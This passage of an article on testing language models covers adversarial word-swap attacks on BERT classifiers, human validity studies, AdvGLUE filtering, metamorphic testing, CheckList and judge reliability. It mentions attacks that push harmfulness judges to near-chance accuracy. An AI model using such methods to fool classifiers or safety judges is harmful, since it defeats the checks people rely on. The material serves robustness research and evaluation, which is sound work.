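The researchers then used people's ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected edits that LanguageTool flagged as introducing errors. The search procedure was still TextFooler's. These are the results for BERT classifiers, with the last column showing the success rate when the strict version leaves out the word-similarity check:

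| Data | Meaning rating, before and after | Success, before and after | Success without word check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41; 4.06 | 85.0%; 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05; 3.94 | 93.2%; 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37; 4.18 | 86.6%; 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5%; 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1%; 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word-similarity check had by far the largest effect, while removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every data set. When workers guessed whether short reviews were real or altered by a computer, they were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler's texts but only 58.8% for the strict version's.

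Morris and colleagues concluded that the classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But their constraints also reject some fair tests. TextFooler changed "this could be a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the classifier switched from negative (99.1% confidence) to positive (86.6%). Most readers would probably give both versions the same label, yet the search under the stricter constraints found no acceptable edit of this review. The success rates are therefore low both because the models are robust and because the constraints are strict.

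### Natural edits can be the least valid

The largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), compared nine word-replacement methods. It surveyed 378 people about altered texts that had fooled classifiers of film and service reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and answered questions about sentiment, grammar, clarity and whether a computer had altered the text. They then saw four more altered texts and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared each of these four texts with its original.

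Participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the seed's label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered texts. Some reviews are hard to label even without edits, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on altered texts. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones.

The methods differed greatly. In this selection, the last column is a rating from 1 to 4:

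| Method | Seed's label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA, a faster genetic search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

BAE's texts raised less suspicion than TextFooler's but kept the label far less often. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack get their replacements from masked language models, which can suggest an antonym that fits the sentence perfectly. TextFooler's synonyms are often clumsy, but people can usually still tell whether the review is positive. A filter for naturalness alone would therefore favour BAE's texts, even though people gave them the seed's label only slightly more often than chance.

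The number of changed words did not significantly affect whether people labeled texts correctly, though larger changes made texts less clear and more suspicious. Limiting edits may therefore help more to keep texts natural than to preserve their labels.

The results on grammar are harder to interpret. When participants saw an altered text next to its seed, they reported new errors 40.6% of the time, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts. The paper also reports that when texts were shown alone, people were less suspicious of the ones with errors. But the questionnaire asked whether a text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" should mean no errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. A reversal would also explain why BERT-Attack's texts had the lowest share of reported errors when shown alone (23.7%) and the highest when shown next to their seeds (55.4%).

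Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment tasks on English reviews of at most 50 words. People may judge edits differently in longer or more formal texts.

### Human filtering in AdvGLUE

A benchmark needs a reliable label for every text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built one called AdvGLUE from five standard language tasks and 14 ways of creating difficult examples. They filtered the output of the automatic attacks in three stages:

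1. A program kept only texts that also fooled the other classifiers used in the attacks, and rejected word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, it kept the texts most similar to their seeds.
2. Crowd workers practised on 20 unaltered examples, with feedback after each answer. Only those who got at least 85% right went on to the main task.
3. Five workers labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to be the same as the seed's.

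Filtering reduced the attacks' average success rate from 63.5% to 6.5% on film reviews, and from 42.3% to 2.0% on judging whether two questions are duplicates.

Wang and colleagues' automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the generated examples, mainly because the examples failed to fool the other classifiers or changed too many words. Workers then checked the rest. Of these, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so people accepted between 30% and 50% of the texts they saw. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what the human checks found when they write that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people.

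The four-vote rule also rejects some good tests. Suppose each worker labels unaltered texts correctly 89% of the time, about the rate in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the workers' errors are independent. At least four of five would then give the right label for about 90% of texts, so the rule would reject about one good test in ten. This loss is acceptable for a benchmark that other people will use for years, but a developer looking for bugs may prefer to keep the doubtful cases.

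### Recent audits and language models as judges

Recent studies still find many invalid tests. *LBA* used GPT-4o to check texts from five attacks that use only BERT's answers. Depending on the attack, GPT-4o gave 61% to 66% of the altered film reviews a label consistent with the original, and rated only 28% to 38% as fluent. It labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, so its errors explain only a small part of the label mismatch.

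In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, a smaller model with public weights. They compared the answers each model gave to a text and to an edited version of it, using 36 rules for how the answers should be related. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview that covers these experiments, reports that people checked 937 apparent failures and found about 62% of them real. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and task. Using language models to edit the texts did not eliminate false alarms.

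Paraphrases are valid much more often when the tester filters them by meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed an automatic filter and agreed with the filter in more than 92% of cases on every benchmark. The study's results were consistent under a stricter rule that kept a paraphrase only if every language model used as a judge accepted it.

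*Brittlebench* counts an edit as valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. A language model judged samples of every kind of edit, and three experts also labelled samples of the edits most likely to cause trouble, such as typing errors and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit preserved all the crucial information.

This figure can't be compared directly with the shares of false alarms above. *Brittlebench* checked edits whether or not they had caused an error, while a search keeps only those that change the model's answer. Invalid edits are more likely to change it. Suppose that two of 1,000 edits are invalid and both change the answer, while 50 of the 998 valid edits do. Invalid edits then make up 0.2% of all edits but 2/52, or about 4%, of the reported failures. Testers should therefore check validity on the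 failures themselves.

A language model used as a judge may also give a different verdict when the tester rewords its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four versions of the instructions for judging tasks. People rated the versions as highly equivalent, averaging 76 out of 100, but the judges' verdicts often differed between versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks can reduce language models' accuracy to near chance on the related task of judging whether a response is harmful.

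It therefore makes sense to test the judge before using it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges of model responses with paraphrases, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and with versions that have the opposite meaning, which should change it. The same method would work for a validity judge, which should, for example, accept "horrific acting" as a replacement for "terrible acting" but reject "terrific acting".

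Human judgment is not a perfect standard for this check either. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two annotators often disagreed about paraphrases, particularly those made by swapping synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether the text sounded realistic.

### What a filter costs

Suppose that a tester generates 1,000 sentences and 800 of them change the model's output. If 30% of the 800 are invalid, there are 240 false alarms and 560 real failures. A filter that removes 90% of the invalid sentences and 20% of the valid ones gives these counts:

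| | Real failures | False alarms | To review | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 560 | 240 | 800 | 70% |
| With filter | 448 | 24 | 472 | 95% |

The filter removes 112 real failures but saves 328 reviews. If sentences take much less time to generate than to review, the tester can recover the loss by generating 250 more. With 1,250 sentences, the filter leaves 560 real failures and 30 false alarms, so the tester finds as many real failures in 590 reviews as in 800 without the filter.

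Generating more sentences won't reveal a kind of failure that the filter always rejects. For example, a strict similarity threshold may remove nearly every test that rearranges a sentence. The tester should therefore also review a small random sample of the rejected sentences.

This invented filter passes 80% of valid sentences and 10% of invalid ones, so a valid sentence is 8 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. Real filters can be much weaker. AEON reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, which implies that a valid test was only about 2.2 times as likely to pass as an invalid one.

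### Typing errors and unnatural text

One could object to filtering out unnatural text at all, because real users make typing errors and write ungrammatical sentences, and a model that fails on such input has a real fault. In *Brittlebench*, word-level changes such as typing errors and misplaced spaces reduced accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These figures are averages over six benchmarks, using the most damaging change of this kind on each.

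Typing errors are also often easier to validate than word swaps. Among AdvGLUE's word-level attacks, the one that misspells words had the smallest share of its texts filtered out on four of the five tasks. Wang and colleagues kept texts with errors as long as the workers agreed on the label. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) reports a similar result for grammatical errors. Two of its authors labelled 200 examples before and after the edits and gave the same answer both times for about 88%. That is fairly close to the usual agreement of about 92% on MNLI without added errors.

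This objection supports testing with errors that users make, at realistic rates, but it doesn't justify every unnatural edit. One tool in the study by Huang and colleagues changed "I went to Danny's this weekend to get an oil change" to "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change". Few users would write that, and it no longer means the same thing.

For security testing, the text doesn't have to look like an ordinary user's, because an attacker can write anything that serves the purpose. A spam message must get its offer across, but it can be full of strange spellings. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal copies of documents and don't mind that the text looks altered, as long as they can read it. But unnatural text is a poor test of whether a model understands well-formed language, because an error may come from the odd wording alone.

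## Deciding what the correct output should be

A valid sentence can serve as a test only if the tester knows what the model should answer. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the correct answer the *oracle problem*. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that for many systems, the only way to know whether an output is right is to do the system's work again.

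Deciding what the correct output should be can be hard in translation. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a father who used Google Translate to read a German zoo's website. According to the English version, children up to 15 could enter free with a valid ID. It omitted that the offer applied only on their birthday, and the staff refused to let his son in free. The English was fluent, so only someone who understood the German could have found the error.

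Testers of image classifiers usually use the seed's label as the correct output or look for disagreement between networks, but both methods work less well for text.

### Labels and disagreement

Reusing the seed's label works only if the seed has a label and the edit leaves it correct. Edits often change the correct label, as the 44% false-alarm rate in the study by Huang and colleagues showed. Many useful seeds, such as customer emails, have no labels. For translation, the "label" is a whole reference text, and even a harmless edit to the source can mean that the reference no longer matches it.

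Differential testing needs no labels. Pei and colleagues argued that if one self-driving car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. This inference is weaker for text because a sentence can have more than one defensible answer. For example, two sound classifiers may disagree on whether the invented review "Exactly the film you would expect from this director" is positive or negative without either being wrong. If each is equally likely to give either answer, they will disagree half the time. DeepXplore's objective rewards inputs on which the models disagree, so a similar search on text would tend to find ambiguous sentences.

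Models can also disagree because they have different purposes. Rawal and Toneva give the example of the sentence "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind." A moderation model for general social media may accept it, while one for children's content may classify it as offensive, and both can be right. But replacing "killer" with "slayer" should not change either model's output.

Disagreement is still useful for deciding what to check. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system for running many models on the same application. In one of its tasks, the first wrong translation to go unnoticed was discovered when a second model, which was being tested to save money, gave a different result. The paper treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely, and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness because models share training data.

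Two long answers will nearly always differ in wording, so counting disagreements isn't enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the perplexity of one model's answer under a second model. High perplexity suggests an error. This signal worked better than the first model's own uncertainty on three benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. It can still miss errors, since a common misconception may have low perplexity.

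### Metamorphic relations

Another approach is to compare a model's answers to related inputs. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication:

```
R_in(x₁, x₂)  ⇒  R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))
```

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, the outputs must satisfy R_out. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x. If it returns 9 for 3 and −9 for −3, it has a bug, and the tester can see this without knowing the square of 3.

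For text, the simplest relation requires the output to stay the same. Replacing one person's name with another in a review should not change the predicted sentiment. Other relations require or forbid a change in a certain direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review must not make its sentiment score more positive. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score for either version of the review.

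If the edit was valid and the relation applies, a violated relation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. A relation can also hold when both answers are wrong. Cho and colleagues ran their tests on labelled data, so they could count such cases. In about 27% of tests, the answer to the seed was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers to seeds. In another 11% of tests, the seed's answer was right but the relation failed. Some of these were false alarms, but others were errors on the edited text that checking the seed's label could not have found.

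### Structure-invariant testing

Some relations concern the structure of the output. He and colleagues assumed that if two sentences differ by one word of the same kind, their translations should have much the same grammatical structure. Their method works as follows:

1. Hide a noun or adjective in the seed, and have BERT propose replacements that fit the context. Keep those with the same part of speech.
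2. Translate the seed and all its variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation to identify the grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object.
4. Count the relations of each type, and add up the differences between the seed's translation and each variant's.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, report the seed together with the variants that differ most.

Suppose the seed's translation has one subject, one object and two modifiers, while a variant's translation has two subjects, no object and one modifier. Each of the three counts differs by 1, so the distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

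In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the version with "cute people". But its translation of the version with "tall people" meant "I live on campus, I am tall." The three English sentences can differ in meaning because the relation requires only a similar structure, so the method avoids much of the difficulty of finding edits that preserve meaning.

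He and colleagues took 200 sentences from CNN articles and checked the reports by hand. Looking at only the most different variant for each seed, they found translation errors in 64 of about 92 reports for Google Translate and 70 of 100 for Bing. Comparing the translations as plain strings gave a lower share of correct reports, 55% for Google and 59% for Bing, because a correct translation can put a phrase in a different place.

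A report counted as correct if either translation contained any error, even one unrelated to the change in structure. Judging how much the comparison helps would also require knowing what share of randomly chosen pairs contain an error. The results are for the translation services of 2019, and He and colleagues noticed that some errors had disappeared after they released their data. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several later methods based on similar relations, including TransRepair, which also tries to repair the errors it finds.

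### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combined metamorphic relations with small hand-written tests in CheckList. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability the model needs, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and a column for each of three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in software.
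- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or should not move it in the opposite direction.

Templates produce many examples at once. In "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", ten options for each blank give 1,000 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". All of them are negative in sentiment. A masked language model can suggest words for the blanks, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones.

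Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences with a positive or negative adjective | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
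| Add a complaint, such as "You are lame." | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

A name or place test failed only if the answer changed and the probability changed by more than 0.1. A test that added a complaint failed only if the score became more positive by more than 0.1.

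These tests can reveal faults that are easy to miss in average accuracy. A BERT classifier had 91.5% accuracy on the film-review sentences containing a negation, yet failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end, like the last one in the table. But a template's failure rate doesn't measure how often users will see the error. A thousand sentences from one template may all fail for the same reason, and users may seldom write sentences like them.

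Templates produce readable sentences with known answers as long as their authors make no mistakes. The CheckList paper's table gives "negative" as the expected answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", which is presumably a misprint. Templates also cover only what their authors thought of. Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many new bugs in a service they already tested extensively. They also thought of cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou".

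A list of abilities helps people think of more cases. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. Participants without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement came with the list, although the templates increased the number of examples per test from 5 to 198.

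### Comparing open-ended answers

CheckList's relations are easy to check because a sentiment service returns a label and a number, but current language models usually write free text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that the oracle problem is especially severe because many tasks have several acceptable answers. Even a relation that requires "the same answer" therefore needs a way to decide whether two texts are equivalent.

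The simplest way to compare outputs is *exact match*. It works well when the model has to choose from a fixed list, as it did for Cho and colleagues, whose task had three possible labels. For free text it produces many false alarms, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" don't match. Removing punctuation or asking for a short answer in a fixed format helps, but the format may affect the answer.

*Semantic similarity* allows for differences in wording. Cho and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity exceeded 0.8. For relations that require different answers, they used a threshold of 0.4. They chose these thresholds to reduce false alarms while keeping 75% of the real failures in a preliminary sample.

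The measure still made mistakes. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from treating "unknown" and an equivalent response as different. In a task that asked for the relationship between two people or things in a text, 24% of the false alarms involved different answers that were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relationship to Charles I. Similarity can also miss real differences. For example, "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1937" are nearly the same sentence, but they can't both be true.

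A *language model as judge* takes the question and both answers as input, so it can classify "son" and "successor" as compatible and 1932 and 1937 as conflicting. But it may make the same factual errors as the model under test, and its verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded. When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of answers really conflict, and the judge flags 90% of these and 5% of the other pairs. It flags 18 real conflicts and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the flagged pairs really conflict.

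The tester therefore has to measure the judge's error rate on answers whose correct verdict is known. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* warns against having a language model write the wrong answers. A program that makes a wrong answer by altering a correct one in a fixed way can also check the relation between the two, but if a model writes an answer that is supposed to be "fluent but incorrect", a person has to read it to confirm that it is wrong.

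### Random variation between runs

Language models often sample their tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Zheng and colleagues note that software and hardware details can make answers differ even when the model always picks the most probable token.

A language model's answers can vary widely when it repeats the same task. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) gave three models the same classification task three times. The share of answers that differed between repetitions ranged from 0% to 25%, depending on the model, data and prompt. For GPT-4o, this share was at least twice as high with the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples as with either of the other two prompts.

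Random variation can look like a metamorphic failure. Suppose a model calls a borderline review positive in 80% of runs. If a tester makes an edit that doesn't change that rate and runs each version once, the two answers will still differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the test will appear to have failed.

Repeated runs on the unchanged seed give a baseline:

```
effect of the edit ≈ P(seed and edited text get different answers)
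                     − P(two runs on the seed get different answers)
```

If 9% of the edited texts in a test set get a different answer from their seeds, but 6% of the seeds get a different answer when run again, the edits account for only about three percentage points. For a single important case, the tester can run both versions repeatedly and compare the answers. If the seed gets "positive" in 16 of 20 runs and the edited text in 15, there is no evidence of an effect. If the edited text gets it in only 6, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

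Searches make the problem worse because they try many edits and keep the ones that appear to work. If each of 50 harmless edits has a 10% chance of getting a different answer at random, the search has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one "failure". The tester should rerun each reported failure and not count the run that led the search to select it.

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 of their failing tests nine times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% failed only once. They concluded that random variation was not a major concern. But they reran only the failing tests and did not measure how often the answer to an unchanged seed varied, so the results can't show how many failures the edits caused.

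Repeating a test also can't remove every kind of false alarm. An edit that changes the correct answer will make a good model "fail" every time. Among the failures that people checked, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. At most 11% of the false alarms caused by a poor comparison of the outputs occurred in all ten runs.

Zheng and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several answers to the same question and treats large differences in their content as evidence that the model has made something up. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

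### Large metamorphic studies

Zheng and colleagues found 93 studies, published up to April 2026, that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Of these, 70 use it to test the models. Some derive new questions from known facts. Drowzee, for example, applies rules of logic to facts from a knowledge base, so the expected answers don't depend on the model's earlier output.

The study by Cho and colleagues is the most detailed source on false alarms. They collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks from 44 papers, and tested 36 of the relations on four tasks. An earlier study, METAL, had used 13 relations on six tasks but had not checked for false alarms. Across all tests, the relations failed 18% of the time: 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. The rates also differed by task:

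| Task | Relation failed | Relation held, but the seed's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 12% | 21% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 17% | 23% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 13% |
| Identifying relationships in a text | 32% | 57% |

The figures for the last task are probably too high. The data set gives several possible relationships for each text, but Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the correct answer, so a different answer could also have been right.

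Failure rates depended more on the relation than on the model. The highest, 80%, came from a relation that swapped two people or things in a one-way relationship and required the model to give the opposite relationship. Two rules of logic almost never failed. One of them requires that if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not call A and C contradictory. This requirement is weak because it rules out only one of three possible answers.

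About 62% of the failures that people checked were real, so with an 18% failure rate, about 11% of tests probably found real faults. This estimate is rough because the checked sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul", which a reader may not recognize. Cho and colleagues also collected results from 15 earlier studies of language software, where false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 57%. Newer models don't remove false alarms, because these come mainly from the edits and the comparison of outputs.

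The models in this study are old, and their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The relations can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same system. Cho and colleagues suggest running them after every change to the model or its prompt and checking whether the failure rate has risen significantly. If both versions receive the same edited texts, bad edits affect both, so many of the false alarms should cancel out. Developers could then have people label only the inputs on which the new version fails.

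The cause of a failure is harder to find in a language model than in ordinary software, where a failed test often leads developers to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that the cause may lie in billions of weights. Developers can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but this may leave the underlying fault in place.
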